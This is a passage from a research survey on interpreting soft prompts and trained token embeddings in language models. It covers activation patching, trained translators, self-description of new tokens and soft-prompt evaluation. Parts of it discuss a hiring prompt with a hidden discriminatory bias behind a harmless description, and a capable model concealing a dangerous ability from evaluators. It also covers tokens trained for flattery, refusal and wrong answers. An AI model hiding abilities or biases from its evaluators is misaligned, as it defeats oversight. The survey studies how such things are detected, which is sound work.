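2. Write a second prompt with short descriptions of other tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", followed by n placeholders ("x x x").
3. Run the model on the second prompt, and at one layer, the target layer, replace the placeholders' activations with the saved ones.
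4. Let the model continue the text.

If the model processes the copied activations as it would a task description, it should continue with a description in the same format. Unlike a nearest-word reading, this description can be longer or shorter than the soft prompt and can combine information from several positions.

Ramati and colleagues used the same five tasks as Khashabi and colleagues. They trained 12 soft prompts per task, with 7 to 56 vectors each, mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat, and saved versions throughout training. They scored each description on Class Rate, the share of the task's labels that appear in it, and ROUGE-1, its word overlap with the closest of 8 to 10 reference descriptions. The best descriptions named every label and had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9. One for SST-2 was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". They left TREC out of the results because its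 soft prompts had low accuracy and poor descriptions.

#### Better prompts give better descriptions

As training improved a soft prompt's accuracy, InSPEcT's descriptions of it also became more accurate, and longer prompts generally gave better descriptions than shorter ones. Two larger Llama 3 models showed similar trends. This is good evidence that the content comes from the soft prompt, since the second prompt used the same kind of example tasks throughout. When Ramati and colleagues left the second prompt empty or used the nonsense text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet", the output was messier but still included relevant labels. But the method works worst on badly trained prompts, which are often the ones a developer most wants to understand.

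The scores somewhat overstate how good the descriptions are. Class Rate doesn't penalize wrong labels, so an AGNews description that lists "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports! Politics!" and seven more topics gets a full score. Four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions from 1 to 4, and their ratings correlated with ROUGE-1 at 0.66. But of the 36 descriptions in the top ROUGE-1 group, only four received a 4, and half received a 2.

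The examples in the second prompt can also leak into the description. An earlier version of the paper, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), lists "give feedback on a product: positive, negative, or neutral" among the readings of film-review prompts. The labels are nearly right, but the product feedback resembles an example task about customer feedback.

Finding the labels is also the easiest part of the problem. Training makes a soft prompt raise the probability of the label words, and its activations may do the same when patched into another prompt. A list of labels therefore shows which answers the vectors favour, but not necessarily how the model chooses between them.

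#### Finding a shortcut

A second experiment looked for the features that a soft prompt uses. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Some words occur more often with one label, so a model can do fairly well by relying on those words without comparing the sentences. Ramati and colleagues trained ten 14-vector prompts on SNLI, then copied their activations into a prompt containing the question "What features are used for classifying each label in the following task". They counted how often the answers contained words known to predict a label.

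These words became more frequent from early in training, while two comparison groups of words became slightly less frequent. The researchers then tested whether the model acted on the giveaways. Among examples containing each word, they compared how often the model predicted a label with how often that label was correct. If one sentence followed from the other in 65% of the examples with "outside", and the model predicted this for 70%, the bias was 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the word had appeared in the description, and centred on zero when it had not.

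This is the most useful result for InSPEcT because it connects a reading with a fault in the model's behaviour that the task description alone would not reveal. The reported p-value of about 3 in 100 billion overstates the certainty, since all the data come from different stages of the same ten training runs. The researchers also knew which words to look for, while someone examining an unfamiliar prompt would have to pick out the suspicious words from the rest of the output.

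Words missing from a description are less informative than words that appear in it. The descriptions of SST-5 prompts often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", and Ramati and colleagues suggest that such prompts may not capture the full scale. Yet with these prompts the model called 50% of the "terrible" reviews "bad" and labelled 43% correctly, so it often used a label that the descriptions had left out.

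Descriptions also make poor substitutes for the soft prompts. When Ramati and colleagues used three descriptions as written prompts, accuracy fell from 90% to 75% on SST-2, from 96% to 62% on Subj, and from 95% to 8.4% on AGNews. The AGNews result is far below the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because the description only listed topics and didn't tell the model to choose one. Ramati and colleagues say that InSPEcT isn't meant to produce replacement prompts, so a good description may still fail this test.

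### A trained translator

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, treat the problem as translation between languages. Their translator is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they trained the soft prompts for. They train it, using a small LoRA, to turn a soft prompt into the matching description. The hard part is getting enough training pairs, because each needs its own dataset and soft prompt.

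They built two collections. For the classification collection, a larger model from Mistral generated 5,500 sets of five related labels, such as "star, comet, galaxy, planet, nebula", and wrote 100 sentences for each label. The translator had to produce the list of labels. A translator trained on unrelated labels did worse on real tasks. The general collection came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public set of language tasks with written instructions. It had 539 tasks for training and 96 for testing, and the translator had to produce the instruction. Because there were few tasks, they used ten paraphrases of each instruction.

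Every soft prompt had 20 vectors. On new label sets, the translator found 80% of the correct labels. This is strong evidence that it read the vectors, because it could have answered with any word in the language. For the label set "analgesic, antifungal, antibiotic, antiviral, antipyretic", it produced the first four and added "antiseptic". InSPEcT found none of the labels in this collection. For a classifier of musical instruments, it returned "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe", one of the examples in its second prompt.

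Lester and colleagues had already found labels among the neighbours of trained vectors, but Kongsomjit and colleagues didn't compare their translator with a nearest-word reading. So it isn't clear how much of the 80% needed a trained translator.

The translator could also read prompts that worked badly. It recovered all five labels (pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow) from a soft prompt that got only 41% of answers right. This seems to conflict with Ramati and colleagues' finding that better prompts give better descriptions. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt contained the right instructions but the model failed to carry them out. A simpler explanation is that the five labels are hard to tell apart, so the model would make many mistakes even with a well-trained prompt.

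#### Using the translations as prompts

Kongsomjit and colleagues then gave the general translator's output to Llama as a written prompt for each of the 96 test tasks. They scored Llama's answers from 0 to 1 by overlap with the correct ones. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7 and their translations 0.22, or 32% of the original performance. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13% of the original performance. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, compared with 47% of InSPEcT's descriptions.

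The 32% is a better result than it seems, because the original written instructions scored only 0.24 on the training tasks. Even a perfect translation might have kept only a third of the soft prompt's performance. Much of what the soft prompt adds, perhaps including the exact form of the answers, isn't in the instructions.

But the figure is also higher because the researchers sampled ten translations per task and kept the one that did best on the training examples. Before this selection, the translator scored 0.18. Someone with labelled examples could improve a guess in the same way without any soft prompt, so a fairer test would apply the same selection to translations of unrelated soft prompts.

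The translations worked at least as well on GPT-4o-mini, a model from a different company. InSPEcT's descriptions did worse there than the generic prompt. The translations are therefore ordinary language rather than strings that happen to affect Llama, but this result doesn't show that they describe the soft prompts correctly.

#### Fluent mistakes

The general translator's failures are more worrying than its average score because they are hard to spot. It found an average of 78% of the labels on seven classification datasets outside its training collection. For SST-5, a film-review task, it found none of the labels and described the task as sorting sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO", with a rule for each. For TREC, it found three of the six labels and added instructions about cities and object names.

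The translator can get the labels right but make up the task. Its translation of the Subj prompt included both "subjective" and "objective", but described the data as Amazon reviews of food products. In one test task, the model had to decide whether one event could plausibly result from another. The translation kept the answers "plausible" and "not plausible" but turned the question into one about plot holes in stories. Readers can tell from a garbled InSPEcT description that something has gone wrong, but the translator learned to write clear instructions and does so even when it has misread the vectors.

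The translator also learned to describe only what the task is, not how the soft prompt solves it, because its training texts described only the tasks. It would therefore probably describe the discriminatory hiring prompt as a prompt for ranking job applicants. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions leave out the method, and they propose training a future translator on tasks built from known steps so that its descriptions can include those steps.

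### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | How to check its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest words | The vectors and the embedding table | Everything that separates a vector from its nearest word, and meaning that depends on several positions | Compare with the starting words, then try the reading as a written prompt |
| InSPEcT | Access to activations, a choice of two layers, and example tasks | Labels or features that the model leaves out, and most of the content of weak prompts | Change the examples and layers, and repeat with an untrained soft prompt |
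| Translator | Hundreds or thousands of soft prompts with known tasks, all for the same model | How the prompt solves the task, and tasks unlike those in training | Try the translation as a written prompt, and compare it with translations of unrelated soft prompts |

InSPEcT needs no training, but choosing the layers is difficult. Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most pairs of source and target layers give nonsense. They searched all 1,024 pairs in Llama, which took about 25 minutes per task on an Nvidia A100 GPU, and chose the best pair by comparing each pair's descriptions with the correct answers. Someone with an unknown soft prompt doesn't have those answers and would have to find a good pair on other soft prompts, then hope that it carries over. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried this for their two collections, with poor results.

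Training the translator and the soft prompts took about three days. The translator can then translate new prompts for the same model immediately, but a different model needs a new translator. Nearest words take by far the least compute and work for any model whose embedding table is available, so it makes sense to look at them first, mainly for labels and repeated words.

All three methods benefit from a control without the trained vectors. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, an image model wrote descriptions with a soft prompt active, and the researchers condensed them into a written prompt that scored 12.5 for finding objects. The same procedure without the soft prompt produced a written prompt that scored 12.2. Without this control, a reader might have credited the soft prompt with nearly everything in the text.

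Even if a written prompt works as well as the vectors, the reading may be incomplete. The hiring prompt and its harmless description might rank most applicants in the same order. To find the difference, an auditor would need pairs of applications that differ only in the suspected feature, such as the applicant's ethnic group. A reading can help an auditor choose which features to test, as the giveaway words did for SNLI, but it can't rule out others.

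Developers who train their own vectors can also try to make them easier to read from the start. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* reports that training a soft prompt inside a sentence makes it readable. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) asks the model to repeat its soft prompt in words, without copying activations.

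## Asking the model what its embedding means

A user can put a new token in a question like any other word and ask the model what it means. The steered model gives the description, so the user doesn't need hidden activations or a second, trained model. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalisation. It isn't obvious why this works, because the training data never defines the token. The token's name provides no clue either, since the model receives only the vector.

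Earlier experiments found something similar in fine-tuned models. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky bets becomes more likely to call itself "risky". But fine-tuning could itself change how a model talks about its behaviour. When only a new token's embedding is trained, the rest of the model is frozen, so any correct description has to come from its response to that one unfamiliar vector.

### Questions, prewritten openings and a test

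The token affects the model's answer even when the user is only asking about it. To keep the model on the question, Hewitt and colleagues write the start of its reply. One prompt asks for five synonyms, explains that the user wants to understand the model's behaviour, and ends with the training sentence, "Give me a ___ answer", so that the token works as it did in training. The model then continues a reply that begins "Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms for ___:". This opening commits the model to a list without suggesting any of the words on it.

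For longer descriptions, they use a questionnaire with four requests.

| Request | Opening written for the model |
|---|---|
| Give five synonyms for ___ | "Okay, here's a list of 5 synonyms for ___:" |
| Describe what ___ responses are | "Okay, ___ responses are characterized by" |
| Describe the sentiment of the coming answer | "Okay, I'll use a very ___ tone that" |
| Be honest and introspective, and describe the coming answer in words that would work as an instruction | "Here's an instruction that would cause my behavior:" |

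Each request comes in three wordings, which makes 12 questions. Hewitt and colleagues also ask Gemma almost the same questions without the token. They give both sets of replies to Gemini-2.5-Flash, which condenses them into one instruction.

The last step is plug-in evaluation. The researchers replace the token with its synonym or description, rerun the test questions, and calculate how much of the gap between default and training answers this closes. If Gemma's description has nothing to do with the behaviour, the score should stay near zero.

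### The word "lack"

The idea for this test came from an informal experiment with an early single-sentence token, trained with the likelihood loss. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its answer described the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and listed words including "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". The researchers had hoped for something like "short" or "concise", and they first took the list for a negative result, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the blog post about this work.

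Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer". The average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, compared with 1.2 in the training data:

gap closed = (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = 27.1 / 41.7 = 65%

Putting an odd noun in the prompt isn't enough to produce this effect. When Hewitt and colleagues later asked for "a record answer", responses averaged 42.8 sentences, and asking for "a citation answer" reduced the average only to 37.1.

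The word also shortened the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never received the trained vector, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym, a word that produces the target behaviour in a model although people see no link between the word and the behaviour.

People might see a link between "lack" and short answers. A person asked for "a lack answer" might guess that the answer should leave things out. Models may also treat "lack" as a misspelling of "laconic", which means terse. Hewitt and colleagues point out that "lack" shares no subwords with "laconic" or any other synonym they know of. But according to a third-party summary of the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, the word "laconic" sometimes appears when GPT-5 is asked for a "lack" answer. The same summary reports that "lack" reduces GPT-5's answers from 29 sentences to 5.5. If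 GPT-5 is treating "lack" as a typing error, a human reader could do the same.

The blog post claims that "lack" describes the token better than "single-sentence" does, because "lack" and the token both give Gemma a terse tone, while asking for a single-sentence answer doesn't. When prompted with "lack", Gemma wrote a tiramisu recipe that included the line "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." But nobody scored the tone, and an average of 15.8 sentences is far from the single sentence that the token was trained to produce.

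### Descriptions in place of the token

Hewitt and colleagues then tested synonyms and long descriptions for all seven of their simple behaviours. The table shows the share of the gap closed. The best synonym is the one that scored highest on the test, so its figure is somewhat inflated.

| Behaviour | Trained token | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% (detailed) | 24% (voluminous) |
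| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% (exact) | 58% (identical) |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% (statement) | 86% (statement) |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% (solitary) | 5% (single) |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% (unmatched) | 33% (unparalleled) |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% (ineffective) | 44% (nonfunctional) |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% (small) | 24% (tiny) |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

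Long descriptions work nearly as well as the tokens, while single words do much worse. First synonyms average 25%, but this falls to 15% without the single-sentence token, whose first synonym is "statement".

The long description for "like" is the clearest failure. The word "like" makes up 9.3% of the words in Gemma's answers with the token, 3.1% with the description, and 0.3% by default. When asked what the token meant, Gemma described a focus on individual elements, or a response with "a single, focused thought or idea", and never mentioned the word "like" as a feature of the answers. But it wrote many of its replies in the trained style, for example "Okay, so, like, I'm trying to explain why I'm, like, responding this way". Gemini's summary specifies a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and fillers such as "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up the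 fillers from Gemma's writing style. If so, even the 32% came from Gemma demonstrating the behaviour rather than describing it.

The same problem affects the flattery token, whose description scored 100%. When asked to describe flattery answers, Gemma wrongly called them "almost robotic, and often overly formal" in one reply and a playful way of avoiding direct answers in two others. But it also repeatedly called the user brilliant and insightful. Gemini's summary starts with an instruction to compliment the user on their intelligence or curiosity, which Gemini could have written after reading any handful of answers produced with the token.

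The 83% therefore measures what a strong model can learn from the whole transcript, including the style of the replies. Hewitt and colleagues describe it similarly, as the total useful information across many self-verbalisations. It doesn't measure how much of that information came from asking the model about itself. To find out, a researcher could give twelve ordinary answers written with the token to Gemini, none of them responding to questions about its meaning, and test the resulting summary the same way. If that summary also closed 83% of the gap, the questionnaire would add nothing to reading the model's ordinary answers.

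### Three different claims about a description

When a researcher reports that a model explained its token, they could mean that the description sounds right, that it causes the behaviour, or that it states what the vector encodes. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

Gemma's synonyms for the long-answer token include "detailed", "extensive", "lengthy" and "voluminous", which a person who knew the training data might also have chosen. But they work poorly as instructions. "Lengthy" closes 13% of the gap, and "detailed" has either no effect or a slightly negative one (the paper gives both −1% and −6%, apparently because two digits were swapped in a word count). Gemma's answers are also hard to lengthen by other means, since the token itself closes only 36%. An accurate description can therefore get a low plug-in score because the model doesn't follow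 it.

The word "lack" causes much of the behaviour, although it doesn't sound right. The description of the wrong-answer token produces an even higher target score than the token itself, but probably by making the model do something else. The training answers for this token came from a request for factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers. Gemma described them as incomplete, with "truncated sentences, missing words, or simply a random assortment of characters". In other replies, it said it would be friendly and helpful, or would choose its answer from a list that included "banana", "purple" and "algorithm". Gemini turned these replies into an instruction to answer any question with a random word or string of characters.

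That instruction raised the average wrongness rating to 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the token and 7.6 for the training data. A high rating is expected, because a random word is a wrong answer to nearly every question. But the description would lead a reader to expect gibberish from the token, when the training data consisted of wrong answers to the questions. Similarly, the refusal token's description closed 76% of the gap even though it asks for a rigid persona, vague output and stray symbols, while the token's training answers contained made-up excuses for not helping.

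Plug-in evaluation tests only the property that the score measures. A high score is evidence that a description causes this property, but only weak evidence that the description states what the vector encodes. A better test would compare effects of the token and its description that training didn't target, such as how each changes the probabilities of possible next words, or what each does when placed after "not".

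A stricter test would compare two tokens whose training data differ in a hidden way. A researcher could train one token on single-sentence answers and another on single-sentence answers that all mention a place. If only the model's description of the second token mentioned places, and this held over several training runs, the description would contain information from the vector. Hewitt and colleagues did not run such a test.

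### Traces of the starting word

"Solitary" and "lone" are good synonyms for "single", the word whose embedding the token started from, but strange ones for a token that makes the model say "like". Some of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore be left over from the starting word. This is an interpretation of the transcripts Hewitt and colleagues published, and they don't discuss it themselves.

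| Starting word | Trained behaviour | Some of the synonyms Gemma gave |
|---|---|---|
| single | Frequent use of "like" | solitary, lone, isolated, single, alone |
| single | Flattery | unmatched, unrivaled, unique, distinct, individual |
| single | Refusal | ineffective, unproductive, element, component, unit |
| single | Wrong answer | small, tiny, little, mini, micro |
| accurate | Short answer | exact, precise, accurate, identical, corresponding |
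| accurate | Single sentence | statement, declaration, record, verbatim, citation |
| accurate | Long answer | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific, voluminous |

The traces are obvious for "like" and for short answers, where Gemma listed the starting word. The flattery synonyms look like a mixture, since "unique" and "individual" are close to "single", while "unmatched" and "unrivaled" add praise. For the single-sentence token, Gemma repeatedly described the answers as exact quotes, and once offered an example of an "accurate" answer "as you requested", although the request didn't contain "accurate". The synonyms for long answers show no clear trace.

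The same kind of leftover appears in Park and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B, although they don't comment on it. They started both of their tokens from "general". When they asked about the short-answer token, the model listed sensible words such as "momentary", "fleeting" and "brief", then described these as similar in meaning to "Average". In another reply, it compared them to "Average" or "Middling". "Average" and "Middling" are much closer to "general" than to "short". The model seems to have used them where it would otherwise have repeated the token.

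The starting word can't be the whole explanation, because after training Gemma gave clearly different synonyms for the four tokens that began as "single". A leftover word can also be effective. "Exact" closes 36% of the gap for short answers, but "accurate" closes 27% without any training. Plug-in evaluation shows that both words shorten answers, but not whether Gemma produced "exact" because of how training changed the vector.

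This matters most for machine-only synonyms, because they are supposed to look unrelated to the behaviour. If a vector still resembles its starting word, the model will list odd words, and a researcher who tests several may find one that has an effect. This could explain why "unrivaled" appeared in the list for flattery, where it closes 25% of the gap. That is less convincing for "lack", which has no apparent link to "accurate" or "single", although Hewitt and colleagues say only that this token's starting word was semantically vacuous. Wherever "lack" came from, its effect on Gemini still needs an explanation.

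The easiest control is to add a second new token, give it a copy of the starting word's embedding, and leave it untrained. A researcher would ask the same questions about it, with the same openings, and discount any answer that both tokens share. This would take only a few minutes. A more thorough control would train each behaviour from several unrelated starting words and keep only the synonyms that appear every time. Hewitt and colleagues can't make that comparison with their seven tokens, because they trained each behaviour from only one starting word.

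### Two tokens in Mistral

Despite the leftovers, Mistral's descriptions were mostly accurate. Its synonyms for the token that simplifies answers for schoolchildren included "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". When Park and colleagues asked what such responses were like, the model described them as clear, easy to understand and free of jargon.

Park and colleagues used the same 12 questions as Hewitt and colleagues, and the results depended heavily on the type of question. Requests for synonyms or a description of the responses worked well. But when they asked for an instruction that would cause the short answers, the model produced advice to take a deep breath and focus on the present moment. When they asked about sentiment, its answer was about being curious and open to the user's perspective. A researcher who asked only about instructions and sentiment would have concluded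 that the model could not describe what the token did.

Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 condense the replies into instructions, as Gemini had done for Gemma's. One instruction is to give brief, direct answers, and the other is to give simple, child-friendly ones. Both sound right, but there is no evidence that they work as well as the tokens. Park and colleagues describe a plug-in test of the instructions, but their results table has no scores for it.

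When the model tried to describe the token for schoolchildren, it made up the words "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues consider whether the model built "Poornessily" from meaningful parts, with "poor" in the sense of unadorned. A simpler explanation is that the model was trying to say the token and garbled it. The model's correct explanation doesn't show that the invented word means anything, even to the model. Park and colleagues could have tested whether it does by asking for "a Poornessily answer".

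### Soft prompts inside a sentence

An ordinary soft prompt is harder to ask about because it has no name to put into a question. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a small study that Maher published on a personal website in April 2026, tested whether placing the soft prompt inside a sentence during training would help. It used one model, Gemma 3 4B IT, and trained soft prompts of four vectors each for three target behaviours.

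For two of the targets, Maher trained the vectors by distillation to imitate a written instruction, either to be concise or to answer in Spanish. In the usual version, the vectors came before the user's message. In the framed version, they filled the blank in a short sentence: "Be ___", "Act ___", "Please ___", "You should ___", or just "___". Maher changed the sentence between training steps to keep the vectors from depending on any particular one.

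Both versions made the model concise about equally well. The usual soft prompt removed 97% of the KL divergence between the uninstructed model and the model with the written instruction, and the framed one removed 99%. But the model described them very differently.

| Target | Descriptions of the usual soft prompt | Descriptions of the framed soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | "Rewrite."; an instruction to continue the text; a request to summarise the initial instruction concisely | "Be concise."; "Concise."; "Please be brief and concise." |
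| Answer in Spanish | Sentences in Spanish about the instruction at the start of the message | "Please respond in Spanish."; "Speak in Spanish." |

The words nearest to the usual version of the concise prompt did not help explain it. They included "London" and a Bengali word meaning "of individuals", and all had cosine similarities of only about 0.09. When asked to describe the Spanish prompt, the model also followed its instruction, much as Gemma did with "like".

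The concise prompts are the most informative result because the framed and usual versions steer almost equally well, but the model clearly describes only the framed one. A poor self-description therefore doesn't show that a vector has no describable effect, since its training may make that effect hard for the model to describe. Maher's study doesn't show which part of the framed training helps. Variety may have contributed, because the framed soft prompt appeared in several sentences and the usual one in none. A useful test would be to place the usual vectors in a frame only when asking about them.

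#### The features inside the model

Maher also used sparse autoencoders to compare what happened inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by the texts that activate it. If the autoencoder rebuilds an activation badly, the activation is probably unlike those that ordinary text produces.

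The difference was largest at layer 17, near the middle of the network. For the concise target, the usual soft prompt's reconstruction error was roughly 50 times that of random tokens, while the framed version's error was close to that of random tokens. The usual Spanish prompt was much closer to ordinary text, but not as close as the framed version.

The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features at that layer. The usual soft prompt activated 5 of them, mostly features that respond to noise or anomalies. The framed one activated 36 of them, including features labelled "conciseness / summary" and "length / brevity". For Spanish, the written instruction activated 210 features. The usual soft prompt activated 10 of those, and the framed one activated 27.

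Maher concludes that the framed prompt breaks down into the same features as the written instruction. That is too strong, because the framed prompt lacks 496 of the instruction's 532 features, or 93%. The increase from 5 to 36 shared features also needs a comparison with an unrelated word in the same frame. "Be cheerful" would presumably share some features with "Be concise" because both are commands. One feature that appeared in the framed prompts for both targets responds to the position of a command verb, which is unrelated to conciseness or Spanish. The features for brevity are stronger evidence than the total, because an unrelated word would be less likely to activate them.

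#### A target without a written instruction

The third target is the most relevant to discovering something new, because it had no written instruction to recover. Maher changed Gemma's normal helpful manner into dark, theatrical prose by adding a steering vector to its activations, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. The usual soft prompt removed 76% of the KL divergence and the framed one removed 66%.

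When asked about the usual soft prompt, the model generated theatrical commentary and a reference to "The Factotum", a poem it attributed to William Blake. The framed soft prompt produced clearer commands, but some were more useful than others. "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator" describes the style well, and "Emulate J.G. Ballard" at least names a real novelist. The others were "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", who doesn't seem to exist, and "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer".

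Maher sees named characters in all four descriptions and takes this as a sign that the soft prompt had captured the idea of adopting a persona. But the brooding narrator has no name, and a windjammer is a sailing ship. Without the steered text for comparison, a reader couldn't tell which description to believe. Maher didn't report giving the model any of them as an instruction, which would have been a simple way to compare them.

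The feature analysis doesn't settle the question either. The steering vector activated 3,579 features. The usual soft prompt activated 21 of these, and the framed one activated 73. The steering vector's strongest features respond to words about tone, such as "hypnotic" and "decadent", and neither soft prompt activated them. The framed prompt did activate features for proper names and literary self-reference, which fits the replies about characters. But the steering vector did not activate the self-reference feature, so that feature may reflect how the soft prompt imitates the style more than the style itself.

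### A token for dangerous advice

Maher suggests that sentences also explain why models can describe new tokens, since developers train these tokens inside a sentence from the start. Africa and Holmes provide evidence that training a token in sentences isn't enough for a model to describe it. They trained a token for reckless advice on extreme sports in many sentences, including direct questions about the behaviour, and then asked three frozen models what the token meant.

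They asked each model for the token's meaning, a synonym, and the closest English word, and collected 30 one-word answers to each question, or 90 per model. They also asked about an untrained copy of the starting word, "thing", a control that the earlier experiments lacked. The table lists the most frequent answers.

| Model | Trained token | Untrained copy of "thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | imbalance 24, slight 6, risky 4, wrong 4, careless 3, negligence 3 | object 77, item 8, entity 4 |
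| Gemma-4-31B | understand 30, lied 19, succeed 14, lie 4, occurred 3 | object 90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | entity 20, object 16, thing 8, unknown 7, meta 6 | object 58, entity 27, item 5 |

OLMo gave largely the same words for the trained token and the control, so most of its description came from the starting word. Training did change Gemma's answers, but the new ones had nothing to do with danger. Only Qwen's description was partly right, with "risky", "careless" and "negligence" together making up 10 of its 90 answers. Its most frequent answer was "imbalance", and a reader who didn't know the training data might well have settled on that.

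These models are several times larger than the Gemma and Mistral models in the earlier experiments, so small size can't explain the failure. The questions may partly explain it. Africa and Holmes asked for single words, which also did much worse than long descriptions in Hewitt and colleagues' tests. They didn't include the sentence "Give me a ___ answer" in their questions, either. The behaviour is also less closely tied to particular words or answer length. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* names this as a possible limit and notes that nobody has established when self-verbalisation works.

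Qwen's better answers also show a weakness of plug-in evaluation. The instruction "Give a careless answer" raised the frozen Qwen's danger score to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Careless" is a plausible name for the behaviour, but it is a strong instruction and the token is a weak one, so a high plug-in score would be misleading.

When asked whether an answer showed the trait, or which of two answers showed more of it, the models scored between 93% and 100% with every token except those for harassment. Gemma could therefore use the token to pick out reckless advice, even though it defined the token as "understand". The vector carries information about the behaviour that the model can use but leaves out when asked to describe the token. Anyone relying on Gemma's description would have concluded that the token had nothing to do with danger.

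## Using soft prompts to examine a fine-tuned model

The experiments so far tried to explain the trained vectors, but researchers can also use such vectors to examine a model. They can test how close a model is to some behaviour by training longer and longer soft prompts until the behaviour appears. They can examine a fine-tuned model by training a soft prompt that makes the original model imitate the fine-tuned one, then trying to interpret the prompt's vectors.

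Both procedures are appealing because a soft prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If a few vectors make the original model behave like the fine-tuned one, this suggests that fine-tuning only selected behaviour the model already contained. Some of the behaviour may also come from the vectors themselves, since a trained vector can hold a lot of information.

### Counting the vectors a behaviour needs

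Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, calls the necessary prompt length the conditional distance between a model and a behaviour. For a model M, training data D and an acceptable loss T,

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

where L(M, D, n) is the loss that the model reaches with a trained soft prompt of n vectors. A behaviour that needs one vector is "natural" to the model, one that needs hundreds is distant, and one that no prompt produces may be out of reach of any input.

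The measure is meant for safety tests. Failing to find a written prompt that brings out a dangerous ability doesn't show that the model lacks it, and a capable model might even conceal it. Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide its workings from a soft prompt that is also trained by gradient descent. A LoRA would be less suitable because it might add the ability being tested for.

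Many tasks have no obvious threshold T, so Nordby mostly looks for saturation, the length beyond which adding another vector brings no meaningful improvement. The printed formula is L(n+1) − L(n) ≤ ε, which is true whenever an extra vector lowers the loss at all. The intended formula is presumably L(n) − L(n+1) ≤ ε.

The experiments used small open models from the Pythia family. The table shows the loss on new data for the 410-million-parameter model, except for chess, where the largest model tested had 160 million.

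| Vectors | Ordinary text | Repeat one token | Repeat a nine-token string | Predict eight tokens further ahead | Find a path on a grid | Predict chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.64 | 19.8 | 15.46 | 12.3 | 3.69 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 0.158 | 2.82 | 7.48 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 0.0003 | 1.82 | 7.26 | 0.635 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 2.66 | 0 | 0.557 | 7.16 | 0.544 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 2.66 | 0 | 0.0023 | 7.10 | 0.588 | 1.01 |

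A loss of x means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−x, so 0.158 corresponds to 85% and 7.10 to less than 0.1%. Ordinary text is a control, since the model had already trained on exactly this task and no prompt should improve its performance. None of the prompts did. For pathfinding and chess, a small network computed the vectors from conditions such as the players' ratings, so the prompt could specify a particular standard of play.

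The tasks clearly differ in how many vectors they need. One vector achieves most of the reduction in loss for repeating a token, while the chess loss was still falling slightly at 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.91. But the measured distance depends on the chosen loss threshold. Among the lengths Nordby tried, a threshold of 1 gives a distance of 4 for pathfinding and 256 for chess. A threshold of 0.6 gives 16 for pathfinding and none for chess, because the chess loss never fell that low. The same loss also doesn't mean the same competence on different tasks. Even with the best chess prompt, the model struggled to produce legal moves, and Nordby suspects that the vectors mainly improved surface features such as the format of a move.

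Using saturation avoids the need for a threshold, but a short distance to saturation means little unless the model also performs the task well at that point. Predicting further ahead improves very little after the first vector, so by this measure it would be one of the model's most accessible behaviours, even though the model still can't do it. The vectors may just have shifted its predictions towards common words.

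Vector length also complicates comparisons between models. Larger models tended to get more out of each vector, but their vectors are longer, with 1,024 numbers in the 410-million-parameter Pythia and 512 in the smallest model.

Nordby also tried to undo fine-tuning with soft prompts. The chat version of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, predicts web text slightly worse than the original, with a loss of 2.334 compared with 2.310. A soft prompt of 64 vectors lowered this to 2.294. The original also improved with its own prompt, to 2.285, so the gap between them shrank from about 0.025 to 0.009. But the prompted chat model was still far more likely than the original to write dialogues, and it was more willing than before to play an assistant with questionable behaviour. Web text contains few such dialogues, so the loss barely reflected these differences.

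### Making the original model imitate the fine-tuned one

The distillation loss that trains a token to copy a written prompt can also train a soft prompt to imitate a fine-tuned model, with the fine-tuned model as the teacher. The targets don't have to come from a model. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) uses the same loss to train soft prompts towards chosen probability distributions.

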